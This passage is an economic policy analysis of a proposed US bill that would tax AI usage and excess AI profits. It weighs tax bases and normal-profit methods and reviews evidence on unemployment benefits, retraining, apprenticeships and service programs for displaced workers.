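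The usual way to spare business inputs is to refund the tax to business customers, as countries with a value-added tax do. That would defeat Kelly's purpose, because consumers would pay the tax on their chatbots while employers automated work tax-free. Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Tax that his charge would instead apply to "large-scale corporate AI use" and not to consumers. The disagreement is over whether slowing automation is a drawback or a goal. The American Prospect op-ed calls for an AI tax partly "to slow down job loss", so its supporters would count an employer's choice of the person at $10.30 as a success. Kelly mainly presents his taxes as a way to raise money for workers. On that view, the distortion is a drawback, though perhaps an acceptable one if the rate is low.

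### Data, tokens, computing power or sales

Tokens would be a better base than bytes for most purposes. Companies already bill for text by the token, and billing records normally include hidden reasoning. Tokens also treat images more sensibly. Google counted a standard image from its Gemini 2.5 Flash Image model as 1,290 tokens, or about half of one 10-kilobyte unit of text. Under the byte tax, a 2-megabyte image counts as 200 units. But each developer sets its own definition of a token, so the law would need a standard conversion.

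Computing power would capture the agent's three hours of work, but it is much harder to observe. Chips differ greatly in speed, and a company may use the same chips to train a new model and to answer users. Electricity is a practical substitute because data centers already have meters. Thomson Reuters describes a House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Such a tax would be easy to audit, but it would also apply to electricity used to stream films and store photos. Because it would tax energy use instead of AI usage, it would suit a fund for the power grid better than one for displaced workers.

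A tax on AI sales avoids most of the problems above. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a version of it in an interview with Axios in May 2025. He called it a "token tax", but it would be a tax on revenue, taking perhaps 3 percent of the money an AI company makes when someone uses its model. A 4 percent revenue tax would take 1 cent on the report in the table, a fifth of a cent on the image, and 40 cents each on the video and the agent's answer. Compression would not change those amounts, and the tax would fall along with prices. Like the byte tax, it would apply to companies that are losing money.

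Sales revenue is probably the best of these bases for making the companies that gain most from AI pay, which is how Senator Mark Kelly describes the bill's purpose. But companies often sell AI as part of a larger product, such as an office software subscription, and would have to estimate how much of the price is for the AI. They could keep that estimate low. A revenue tax would also miss the AI that a company uses to do its own work. If Amazon replaced some of its office staff with a model it had built, it would have no AI sales to report, but a usage tax could still apply because the model would generate data and use tokens.

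## How would the excess profits tax on AI firms work?

The excess profits tax would apply to AI firms' profits above a level the law treats as normal. Unlike a tax on AI sales, it could reach some of what a company gains by automating its own work, because the savings raise its profit. Of the bill's three taxes, it is the closest to how supporters describe the bill. In an endorsement in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Phoenix mayor Kate Gallego praises him for putting "some of the profits from artificial intelligence" into American workers.

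Press accounts give very little detail about the tax. Roll Call puts "excess profits" in quotation marks, which suggests the phrase comes from the bill. Its article does not give the rate, the rule for normal profit, the definition of an AI firm or the way the tax would fit with the 21 percent corporate income tax. For illustration, the examples below assume a 30 percent rate and, where it matters, a 10 percent normal return.

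### Two ways to set normal profit

Governments have usually set normal profit in one of two ways. One is a fixed return on *invested capital*, roughly the money shareholders have put into the company or left in it. The other is the company's own average profit in earlier years.

- Return on capital: excess profit = this year's profit − (allowed return × invested capital)
- Earlier years: excess profit = this year's profit − average profit in the base years

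Suppose a company has $100 billion of invested capital and earns $40 billion this year. In the previous four years it earned $24 billion, $28 billion, $32 billion and $36 billion, an average of $30 billion.

| | Return on capital | Average of earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal profit | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Excess profit | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Tax at 30 percent | $9 billion | $3 billion |

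The company would owe three times as much under the first method. It has earned well over 20 percent on its capital for years, and the second method counts those high profits as normal.

For a young company the result can be the opposite. Suppose a developer with $60 billion of capital makes its first profit, $5 billion, after four years of losses. A 10 percent return on its capital would be $6 billion, so it would owe nothing under the first method. Under the second, its normal profit would be no more than zero, and it would owe $1.5 billion. Averaging therefore favors companies that were already very profitable before the tax began.

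The choice of base years matters too. If the four-year average moves forward each year and the first company keeps earning $40 billion, its excess profit falls from $10 billion to $6 billion, $3 billion, $1 billion and then zero. The tax would disappear even though profits hadn't fallen. Fixed base years avoid this, but after a decade they become an odd basis for comparison.

The capital method would favor companies that own data centers over companies whose main asset is knowledge. The Tax Foundation cites an estimate that a few of the largest cloud companies will spend $581 billion on capital projects in 2026. At a 10 percent allowed return, that much new capital would exempt about $58 billion of profit a year from the tax, before depreciation reduces the capital's value. Accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so a model that cost billions to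 develop may add almost nothing to a developer's measured capital.

### Fitting the tax with the corporate income tax

The corporate income tax on $40 billion is $8.4 billion if no tax breaks reduce it. Congress could combine the two taxes in at least three ways, shown here for the company above under the capital method:

| Method | Excess profits tax | Corporate income tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
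| Charge both taxes in full | $9 billion | $8.4 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Deduct the new tax before calculating the income tax | $9 billion | $6.5 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Measure excess profit after income tax | $6.5 billion | $8.4 billion | $14.9 billion |

If both taxes applied in full, the government would take 51 cents of each additional dollar of profit. Under either of the other methods, it would take about 45 cents.

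A bigger question is which measure of profit to tax. Taxable profit can be far below the profit a company reports to shareholders, partly because of bonus depreciation, which the 2025 tax law made permanent. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes another reason, which is that companies use accounting maneuvers to make profits appear to arise in low-tax countries. It says technology companies "have long been particularly aggressive" in this practice.

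If Kelly's tax starts from taxable profit, it will have these problems and may raise little revenue during a building boom. Starting from the profit in a company's published accounts would help, since those accounts spread the cost of a data center over its useful life. Congress partly did this in 2022, when it created a 15 percent minimum tax on the reported profits of very large companies, but it let them keep using the faster tax depreciation.

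### Who is making money from AI?

In October 2026, Ramzanali still counted OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, as unprofitable. According to press reports, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $4.3 billion, xAI lost about $1.5 billion in the third quarter of that year, and Anthropic used up about $5.6 billion in cash during 2024. The companies have grown so quickly that these figures are a poor guide to their future results, but the losses show why they might not owe a tax on profit soon.

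Their suppliers and distributors are in a very different position. The table gives each company's net profit for its 2025 financial year (for Nvidia, the year that ended in January 2026) and the federal tax breaks that Ramzanali reports for 2025. The last two columns show the results of the two methods, using shareholders' equity at the start of the year as capital and the previous four years as the base.

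| Company | Net profit | Federal tax breaks | Excess over a 10 percent return | Excess over four-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $18.4 billion | $100 billion | $55 billion |
| Nvidia | $120 billion | $6.8 billion | $112 billion | $91 billion |
| Microsoft | $102 billion | $18.7 billion | $75 billion | $28 billion |
| Amazon | $78 billion | $17.4 billion | $49 billion | $48 billion |
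| Meta | $60 billion | $13.7 billion | $42 billion | $19 billion |

These are worldwide after-tax profits from everything the companies do, so they greatly overstate what a tax on American AI profits could reach. But they do show how much the method matters. Microsoft's excess profit is almost three times as large under the capital method, because it was already very profitable before the AI boom. Amazon's barely changes, because a loss in 2022 lowers its average. Nvidia's excess is huge under either method. It pays other companies to make the chips it designs, so it began the year with only $79 billion of equity and then earned $120 billion.

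In the figures Ramzanali cites, Microsoft's effective federal tax rate was 2.4 percent, between Amazon's and Meta's. A company can therefore have a large excess profit under one measure of profit while paying very little tax on its profit under another.

If "AI firm" means a company that develops AI models and does little else, the tax would raise nothing while the developers lose money, and probably not much for some time afterward. Current law lets a company use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in a later year. A developer with $40 billion of accumulated losses that earned $10 billion a year would pay tax on only $2 billion a year for the first five years. If the same rule applied to the excess profits tax and the law exempted even a modest return on capital, the developer might owe no excess profits tax in those years.

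If a wider definition included chipmakers and cloud companies, they would pay most of the tax. There is a reasonable case for this. AI developers spend much of their investors' money on chips and computing, so some of the developers' losses become profits at Nvidia and Microsoft. But if investors stopped funding the developers, the suppliers' excess profits could vanish before the developers had earned any.

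Taxing AI firms based on size would avoid the problem of losses, but the tax would no longer be based on profit. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) notes that Sanders's bill, which would take its tax in company stock, applies to AI companies with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts. Profits may still matter politically. In June 2026, an analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center told Roll Call that strong AI profits, if they came, could push lawmakers to act.

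### Separating AI profit from other profit

Alphabet sells ads, phones, cloud services and AI subscriptions, and uses AI in all of them. A tax on its AI profit would need a way to separate that profit from the rest. Wamhoff and colleagues call defining AI "a major challenge" for any tax aimed at it, and separating out the profit is harder than deciding which products count as AI.

The simplest method is to divide profit in proportion to sales. If AI products brought in 10 percent of a company's revenue, the law would treat 10 percent of its profit as AI profit. The calculation is easy to check but often wrong. A company might lose money on a chatbot while earning a lot from search ads, and the formula would tax an AI profit that did not exist. It would also miss AI that isn't sold separately, such as a model that makes Meta's ads more effective.

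The law could instead treat the AI division as a separate business and estimate what the other divisions would pay for its services. Suppose running a model for the ad division costs $4 billion. The AI profit is $1 billion if the ad division pays $5 billion for it, and $8 billion if it pays $12 billion. The company's total profit is the same either way, so the company would argue for the lower price to reduce its tax. Tax authorities already have long disputes over prices like this when companies sell patents and services to their own foreign subsidiaries. To judge these prices, they look for similar sales between unrelated companies, but few companies sell anything comparable to Google's most advanced internal systems.

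Sanders's bill would make companies split up before the tax applied. Mollenkamp reports in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill's text calls for "structural separation" of AI from other business. The split would produce separate accounts, but it is a drastic step to take just to calculate a tax, and the new AI company would still have to agree on prices with its former parent.

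Congress could avoid the division by taxing all the excess profit of any company that does enough AI business. This would be much easier to administer, but it would tax Amazon's profit on groceries and Microsoft's on video games. Reported profit can also include gains on investments that a company hasn't sold. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain before tax, mainly from the increased value of its stake in Anthropic, which was losing money at the time. The regular income tax generally ignores such gains until the owner sells, but a tax on reported profit would include them unless Congress made an exception.

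### Earlier excess profits taxes

The United States taxed excess profits during both world wars and the Korean War. In 1917, Congress taxed returns above roughly 7 to 9 percent of invested capital at graduated rates of 20 to 60 percent. The tax raised a lot of money, but companies and the Treasury argued constantly over how to value capital, especially patents and goodwill. Congress repealed the tax, effective in 1922.

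In World War II, a company could exempt from the excess profits tax either a return of up to 8 percent on its capital or 95 percent of its average profit from 1936 to 1939, whichever was larger. The rate reached 95 percent, but Congress capped a company's combined income and excess profits taxes at 80 percent of its income and promised to refund part of the tax after the war. Companies whose prewar profits were unusually low could apply for relief, which led to years of disputes. The tax ended after 1945.

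Congress brought back the excess profits tax for the Korean War, from July 1950 to the end of 1953. The tax added 30 percent to the regular corporate tax, which reached 52 percent, so a company could owe 82 cents in tax on an extra dollar of profit. A dollar spent on advertising then cost its shareholders only 18 cents, and critics complained that the tax encouraged waste. Congress also wrote special rules for fast-growing companies, because their earlier profits were a poor baseline.

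The European Union adopted a similar tax in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. Member states had to tax oil, gas, coal and refining companies at a rate of at least 33 percent on profits more than 20 percent above their 2018–2021 average, unless they had an equivalent national tax. The 20 percent margin let profits grow somewhat before the tax applied. In the first worked example, the same margin would raise normal profit from $30 billion to $36 billion and cut excess profit from $10 billion to $4 billion.

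These taxes all followed a sudden outside event, so lawmakers could use the years before it as a baseline. The AI boom has no such clear starting date. Congress might choose the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Nvidia's profit averaged only about $5 billion over the four financial years ending in January 2023. Almost all of its $120 billion profit would count as excess, including whatever it would have earned through ordinary growth. Wars also end, while Kelly's fund would need money for as long as AI kept displacing workers.

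### Would the tax discourage investment?

Economists have long argued that a well-designed tax on excess profit discourages investment less than a tax on all profit. Suppose investors require a 10 percent return, and a data center would earn 10 percent before tax. A 21 percent tax on all profit would leave them 7.9 percent, so they wouldn't build it. If the tax applied only to profit above 10 percent, they would owe nothing and would build it. If the data center would earn 15 percent, a 30 percent tax on the excess would leave them 13.5 percent, so they would still build it.

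The same reasoning applies to prices. If a chipmaker already charges the price that earns it the most profit, that price is still the most profitable after the government takes 30 percent of the excess. Shareholders would bear most of the tax, at least in the short run. The advertising and usage taxes raise the cost of each sale, which gives companies a direct reason to charge more. Of the three taxes, the excess profits tax therefore best fits the promise that the industry will pay.

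The corporate income tax already works somewhat like an excess profits tax when companies can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. A company that buys a $100 server saves $21 in tax that year. If the server brings in $110 a year later, the tax is $23.10, which is what $21 would have grown to at 10 percent. The government has in effect paid 21 percent of the cost and taken 21 percent of the proceeds, so a normal return is in effect untaxed. The economist E. Cary Brown described this result in 1948. The Tax Foundation's Andrew Lautz, Richard DiSalvo and Garrett Watson, quoted by Thomson Reuters, defend immediate deductions for data centers and prefer to tax the resulting profits.

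That is a serious argument against a separate tax, since Congress could keep the deduction and raise the 21 percent rate without defining AI or normal profit. The argument is weaker if the company borrows to buy the server, because it can usually deduct much of the interest as well, which can turn the tax break into a subsidy. Wamhoff and colleagues would sharply limit interest deductions for this reason.

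The main objection to taxing excess profits is that it can penalize risk. Suppose a startup plans a $1 billion project that has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $6 billion a year later and otherwise brings in nothing. The project brings in $1.2 billion on average, a 20 percent return, so investors who want 10 percent would back it. If it succeeds, the profit is $5 billion, of which $4.9 billion is excess, and a 30 percent tax takes $1.47 billion. That lowers the average to about $906 million, less than the project costs. The tax would stop a worthwhile project whose average return was only modestly above normal.

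The problem arises because the government would tax successful projects without sharing the losses from failed ones. If it also paid the startup 30 percent of its shortfall when the project failed, including both the lost $1 billion and the normal return it didn't earn, the average result would be $1.17 billion and investors would go ahead. But Congress would find it very hard to defend sending checks to failed AI companies. It could instead let companies carry losses forward with interest, but a startup that closes could not use them.

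Alphabet would face much less of this problem because it could deduct the losses from a failed project from its excess profit elsewhere and recover much of the 30 percent at once. Unless the law treated losses generously, the tax would make risky AI projects more attractive to the largest companies than to the startups competing with them.

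## What would the fund pay for, and do such programs work?

The fund's higher unemployment benefit would pay at least 75 percent of former wages for 26 weeks, and it is the only program with specific figures. Roll Call quotes a few phrases from the bill about the others, and the endorsements that Senator Mark Kelly released add some details, including support for training and apprenticeships. Press accounts do not cover who would qualify for those programs, which agencies would run them or how the fund would divide its money. But the federal government has run or paid for similar programs, and economists have studied most of them.

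### Unemployment benefits at 75 percent of wages

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance under federal rules and pays for it mainly with a tax on employers. Workers generally qualify if they earned enough over roughly the past year, lost their job through no fault of their own and are looking for another. Many states pay about half of the former wage, up to a weekly maximum that varies greatly by state.

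Suppose a worker in Phoenix earned $1,200 a week. Arizona's formula would give her $624, but the state has capped benefits at $320 since 2022. New Jersey, one of the more generous states, pays 60 percent of former wages, up to a maximum of $875 in 2025, so she would get $720 there.

| | Arizona | New Jersey | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly benefit | $320 | $720 | $900 |
| Share of former wage | 27 percent | 60 percent | 75 percent |
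| Maximum weeks | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| Most she could receive | $7,680 | $18,720 | $23,400 |

Arizona's 24-week limit applies while the state's unemployment rate is below 5 percent. The bill would triple what this worker could receive in Arizona and increase it by a quarter in New Jersey. Her effective replacement rate would be a little above 75 percent, because workers pay income tax but not payroll tax on unemployment benefits. Her old wage was about $1,108 a week after payroll tax, and $900 is 81 percent of that.

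The bill would also lengthen unemployment benefits in some states. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) gives the current standard as up to 26 weeks, but Florida and North Carolina stop paying after 12 weeks when unemployment is low.

Roll Call doesn't mention a cap on the weekly benefit. Without one, a programmer who earned $4,000 a week would get $3,000, more than nine times Arizona's maximum. Some of the jobs most exposed to AI are well paid, so a low cap would leave many of the people Kelly has in mind with far less than 75 percent of their former pay. But lawmakers would find a $3,000 weekly benefit awkward to defend, so they would probably add a cap.

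If the fund paid for the increase by topping up each state's benefit, it would pay $580 a week for the worker in Arizona and only $180 for the one in New Jersey. States that pay little would get the most federal money, and every state would have a reason to cut its own benefits and let the fund make up the difference. To prevent such cuts in 2020, Congress made its extra pandemic benefits conditional on states keeping their benefit formulas. If the bill instead required states to pay the 75 percent themselves, they would have to raise taxes on employers, which would make workers more expensive compared with AI.

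A top-up has a drawback too. Employers usually pay a higher unemployment tax rate after laying people off, which discourages layoffs a little. But an employer that replaced its staff with AI would pay nothing extra for benefits from the fund, unless it was one of the technology companies paying Kelly's taxes.

States could have trouble even calculating the benefits. When Congress raised benefits in March 2020, officials warned that many states' old computer systems could not quickly calculate a benefit proportional to each person's wage. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, which gave most recipients more than they had earned at work. States would need time and money to prepare for a 75 percent rule.

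Raising unemployment insurance benefits wouldn't help most unemployed Americans, because only about three in ten have received them in recent years. Many of the others quit, worked for themselves, have never had a job or didn't apply. A graduate who can't find a first job because AI now does the junior work would get nothing. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, calls for broader eligibility as well as larger and longer benefits. Senator Ron Wyden's competing bill would also cover more kinds of workers, according to Blake.

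### How higher benefits affect job search and hardship

People with higher benefits tend to take longer to find work. American studies from before the pandemic vary widely, but a typical estimate is that raising benefits by 10 percent lengthens unemployment by about 5 percent. If the worker in the example would otherwise have spent 15 weeks out of work, the increase from New Jersey's benefit would add about two weeks, and the increase from Arizona's would add about ten. The Arizona increase is much larger than those economists studied, so that figure is only a rough sign that the effect could be large in states with low benefits.

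The pandemic tested the effects of a very large increase. Peter Ganong and colleagues (2024) used bank records to follow people who received the $600 supplement and a later, smaller one. The money raised their spending substantially and slowed their return to work only slightly. This is encouraging, but recipients knew the supplements were temporary, and many expected their old employers to call them back. A permanent benefit for people who have lost their jobs permanently could slow their return to work more.

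Unemployment benefits can give people with no savings time to look beyond the first job on offer. Raj Chetty (2008) estimated that about 60 percent of the effect of benefits on the length of unemployment came from people having enough cash to keep looking, and the rest from a weaker incentive to work. It is less clear whether the extra time leads to better jobs. A study of longer benefits in Austria found slightly higher wages afterward, while a German study found slightly lower wages.

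The evidence that benefits prevent hardship is much stronger. Jonathan Gruber (1997) compared American households' food spending before and after a job loss, using differences in benefits across states and years. He estimated that food spending would fall by 22 percent without benefits, and that each 10 percentage points of wage replacement reduced the fall by about 2.7 points. Applying his estimates to the example gives a fall of about 15 percent with Arizona's benefit, 6 percent with New Jersey's and 2 percent with Kelly's. Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer (2018) estimated that longer and larger benefits during and after the Great Recession prevented about 1.3 million foreclosures.

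Supporters also argue that benefits help the wider economy. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, puts the gain at nearly two dollars of local economic activity for each dollar of benefits, which is toward the high end of the estimates. That figure is plausible in a recession, when shops and factories have spare capacity, but the gain would be much smaller if AI displaced workers while the rest of the economy was booming.

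These results probably carry over to AI better than the evidence on any of the fund's other programs, because a mortgage payment is due whatever caused the layoff. The main doubt is that a layoff can reduce a worker's earnings for many years. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) studied men with at least three years at a large employer who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who earned $62,400 a year, those losses would be about $87,000 and $175,000, while the bill would pay at most $23,400 in benefits.

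Much of that loss comes from lower wages in later jobs, which no unemployment benefit would replace. But long job searches matter too, and they get longer in a slump, when 26 weeks of benefits may run out before there are jobs to find. Wyden's bill would double the limit to 52 weeks if unemployment rose sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Blake gives the trigger as an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent.

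### Retraining workers who lost jobs to trade

Training is the most common answer in Congress to AI job losses, and CBS News found that many of the recent bills focus on it. Kelly's supporters describe several kinds of training. Karla Schumann of Teamsters Local 104 mentions apprenticeships, and Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, mentions AI literacy, college-level education and help for mid-career workers.

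The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. A group of workers, their union or their employer petitioned the government, which had to decide whether trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs. If it approved the group, each worker could get free training. In later versions of the program, workers in training could also receive up to 130 weeks of income support, including regular unemployment benefits.

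Trade Adjustment Assistance failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, as Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) points out. No group of workers qualified in the first seven years. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) found that in the parts of the country that faced the most competition from Chinese imports, disability payments rose more than 30 times as much as payments from the program. Many people who might have retrained seem to have left the workforce instead.

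Studies disagree on whether the program helped those who took part. The research firm Mathematica (2012) matched participants in 26 states with similar people who had claimed only ordinary unemployment benefits. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less. Benjamin Hyman (2018) reached a much more favorable result. Some government investigators approved more petitions than others, so similar groups of workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their case, and Hyman used this variation to estimate the program's effect. Among about 300,000 displaced workers, those whose petitions were approved gave up around $10,000 in income while they trained but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years.

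Hyman's method is more convincing. The people in Mathematica's comparison group may have lost their jobs for less serious reasons, while how lenient an investigator was had nothing to do with the workers' prospects. Mathematica also followed people for only four years, and participants spent much of that time in classrooms or in the recession that began in late 2007. Still, Hyman's result applies to borderline petitions, since lenient and strict investigators would agree on the obvious ones. The yearly gain in earnings had also disappeared by the end of the decade.

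Most of the workers in these studies came from factories, and they could move into fields that imports did not threaten. Someone who retrained as a bookkeeper in 2005, for example, was safe from Chinese competition. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI in 2027 has to guess which occupations will stay safe from AI long enough to justify a year or two of study. She probably has more education than the factory workers had and may learn a new job faster, but her old wage will usually be harder to match.

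### Should help depend on AI having caused the layoff?

Trade Adjustment Assistance required proof that trade had caused the job losses, and an AI version would be harder to run. The government has detailed records of imports, but nobody keeps comparable records of which tasks a company has given to software. Suppose an insurer lays off 200 claims clerks in the same year that it adopts an AI system, opens an office in Manila and loses its biggest customer. Any of these could have caused the layoffs, and an investigator could spend months trying to find out which did. Companies might also avoid admitting that AI was the cause, or blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

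Equitable Growth concludes that future help must be fast and large enough to match the disruption, which is difficult if every group has to prove that it qualifies first. The Economic Policy Institute lists two challenges for a separate AI unemployment program: eligibility and the risk that Congress might not renew it. Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new groups in July 2022 when Congress let its authority lapse. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, is more favorable to a separate program and recommends exploring one for automation that could expand as the effects on jobs grew.

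Roll Call's description of Kelly's unemployment benefit doesn't mention any test of what caused the layoff. If the bill has no such test, the clerks would get their $900 a week without an investigation, and so would a cook whose restaurant closed because of a rent increase. That would weaken the link between the taxes and AI, but it's the better choice for the workers, because the cook has the same bills to pay as the clerks.

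Wage insurance, a part of Trade Adjustment Assistance that worked well, is missing from Roll Call's list of Kelly's programs. It paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total. The program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits. It would suit people leaving AI-exposed office jobs, many of whom will have to accept a pay cut. It would also reward them for taking a job, whereas a higher unemployment benefit stops when they do.

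### The national experiment on job training

The most important test of ordinary federal job training began in 2011. Local job centers then offered job listings and other basic services, more intensive help from a counselor, and vouchers for training courses. Mathematica randomly assigned about 35,000 people in 28 areas to receive the basic services alone, the basic services plus counseling, or all three.

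After 30 months, people who could see a counselor had earned noticeably more than those who had only the basic services. Offering training money as well made no clear difference to employment or earnings.

The second result is weaker evidence against training than it seems. Many people in the groups without vouchers took courses anyway and paid for them in other ways, such as with federal Pell Grants for low-income students. The experiment therefore measured the effect of offering one more source of money. Thirty months is also a short time to recover wages lost while studying. But the result does point to a risk for Kelly's fund, which could easily pay for courses that people would have taken without it. This has become more likely since July 2026, when Pell Grants began to cover training programs as short as eight weeks. The counseling result is more useful, because a few hours with a counselor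 cost far less than a course.

Federal training seems to help people displaced from steady jobs less than it helps low-income job seekers. Fredrik Andersson and colleagues (2013) studied two states and found moderate gains in employment and earnings for low-income adults but none for displaced workers. Of the two groups, displaced workers are more like the people Kelly wants to help, though the study was not randomized.

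The subject of the training matters a lot. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (2005) followed displaced workers in Washington State who enrolled in community colleges. A year of technical, mathematical or scientific courses raised long-term earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while a year of less technical courses had very little effect. The once-obvious advice that displaced workers should study something technical may still be right for nursing or refrigeration repair, but it looks much riskier for programming.

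### Training for one industry

The best results come from *sectoral training*, which prepares people for jobs in one local industry. A program asks employers which skills they need and selects applicants who are likely to finish. It then teaches a course that leads to a recognized certificate, often helps with problems such as childcare, and introduces graduates to employers. Equitable Growth likewise recommends high-quality training for in-demand jobs.

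Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found that they raised earnings by about 12 percent to more than 30 percent. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, since many people in the comparison groups also found work.

Year Up, one of the most successful programs, gave people aged 18 to 24 with a high school education about six months of classes and a six-month internship, with a stipend throughout. In a trial of about 2,500 applicants, those who were given a place were still earning several thousand dollars a year more than the others after seven years. The program cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half through fees for the interns. Project QUEST in San Antonio supports people through community college courses, mostly in health care. In a smaller trial of 410 people, its participants earned about $5,000 more than the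 comparison group in the sixth year.

Training programs with similar designs can produce very different results. The WorkAdvance trial tested four organizations that followed the same model. Per Scholas, which trained people in New York for computer support jobs, raised trainees' earnings by about a quarter in the second year. St. Nicks Alliance, which trained people in the same city to clean up environmental hazards, had no clear effect.

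These programs would probably help workers displaced by AI less than they helped past participants. Most participants had been earning very little, so a job at $35,000 a year was a large improvement. The worker in the unemployment example earned $62,400 and would lose almost half her pay if she took that job. The programs also turned away many applicants, while a national fund would be under pressure to accept nearly everyone.

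Some of these courses may now be outdated. Year Up and Per Scholas owe much of their success to jobs in computer support and financial operations, which AI is now well suited to doing. QUEST's nursing courses look safer. A program that talks to employers every month should at least notice when they stop hiring, an advantage over a college that revises its courses every few years.

A larger worry is that people who complete a program can take jobs that other workers would have gotten. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested this in France by varying the share of unemployed young graduates in each town who received help finding a job. Those who received help found stable jobs faster, but partly because they got jobs that would otherwise have gone to job seekers without help. This happened especially where educated workers competed for few openings. Trials of sectoral training compare a few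 hundred applicants chosen for training with a few hundred who were not, so they would miss this effect. It could be serious if AI reduced the number of office jobs in a city while the fund trained thousands of people to compete for those that remained. Training for occupations with shortages, such as nursing, would avoid most of the problem.

### Apprenticeships

An apprentice is an employee who learns on the job and takes related classes, usually for one to five years. The Labor Department or a state agency approves registered apprenticeships, and the employer decides whom to hire. Because apprentices are hired from the start, this largely avoids training people for jobs that don't exist.

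The evidence for apprenticeships is favorable but weaker than for sectoral training, because most American studies are not randomized. Mathematica (2012) compared apprentices in ten states with similar people who had enrolled but left very early or completed less of the program. It estimated that those who finished would earn about $240,000 more over their careers than people who had not taken part. Some of that difference would have appeared without the program, because employers pick the applicants they think will do well, and the people who finish are probably more determined than those who leave. The estimate also applies only to apprentices who finish, and fewer than half of American apprentices do.

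Electricians had median pay of about $62,000 in 2024, almost exactly what the worker in the example used to earn, but they typically train for four or five years. Apprentices commonly start at around half the full rate, or about $600 a week here. Kelly's bill would pay her $900 a week while she was unemployed. She would be better off in the long run if she started at once, but for the first 26 weeks the bill would give her a reason to wait. The fund could solve this by letting apprentices keep part of the benefit.

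### Paid service that leads to a career

The bill's most unusual program would give grants for what the bill calls "paid service-to-career pathways". According to Roll Call, these pathways would lead to jobs that rely on "human judgment, trust, physical presence, communication, and relationship-based work". The Reverend Al Sharpton describes the program as paid work that carries a credential. Gene Sperling, the former White House economic adviser, calls it a major expansion of national service and says it could give experience, judgment and managerial skills to entry-level workers "squeezed out by AI".

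The natural model is AmeriCorps, a federal agency that funds service jobs through states and nonprofit organizations. Members might spend a year tutoring children, helping patients at a clinic or repairing trails. They receive a living allowance, roughly $20,000 for a full year in many positions, and about $7,400 toward college or student loans when they finish.

AmeriCorps has done more for civic life than for earnings. The research firm Abt Associates compared members who joined around 1999 with people who had shown interest but didn't enroll. Eight years later, former members were more involved in their communities and more likely to work in some public service fields, but there was little sign that they earned more. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of serving from existing differences between people who chose to serve and those who didn't.

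Randomized trials of related programs also show modest results. YouthBuild combines schooling with building affordable homes, mostly for young people who left high school. The research organization MDRC randomly assigned about 3,900 applicants across 75 sites. After four years, participants were more likely to have a high school equivalency credential and to have enrolled in college, but effects on work and earnings were small and inconsistent. In most trials of temporary subsidized jobs for people leaving prison or receiving welfare, employment rose while the subsidy lasted and then mostly fell back.

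Young college graduates who can't find office jobs are very different from the people in these trials. They may need less help, but they also have less to gain from a basic credential. Year Up is a more promising guide because its interns got a form of paid work experience at companies that could hire them afterward. Kelly's pathways would be more likely to raise earnings if a hospital or school had to show it had permanent jobs before receiving a grant.

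Some research supports the bill's choice of occupations. David Deming (2017) found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012. But his data predate modern chatbots, which already handle much written and spoken communication. Physical presence is probably the quality on the bill's list that AI is least likely to replace.

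Jobs that must be done in person can still pay badly. Registered nurses earned a median of about $94,000 in 2024, but they need two to four years of college. Home health and personal care aides can start with very little training, and their median pay was about $35,000. A short service program can lead quickly to a job as an aide. Becoming a nurse takes much longer than a year of service, so a program could lead to that job only if the grants also paid for the degree.

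For these reasons, the program suits people starting their careers much better than people in mid-career. A 23-year-old without work history would get no unemployment benefit and might welcome $385 a week and some experience, but a laid-off manager receiving 75 percent of her old salary probably wouldn't.

### Help for entrepreneurs and small businesses

The Small Business Administration already funds a national network of centers that offer free advice, and the bill's money for entrepreneurs and small businesses might go through them.

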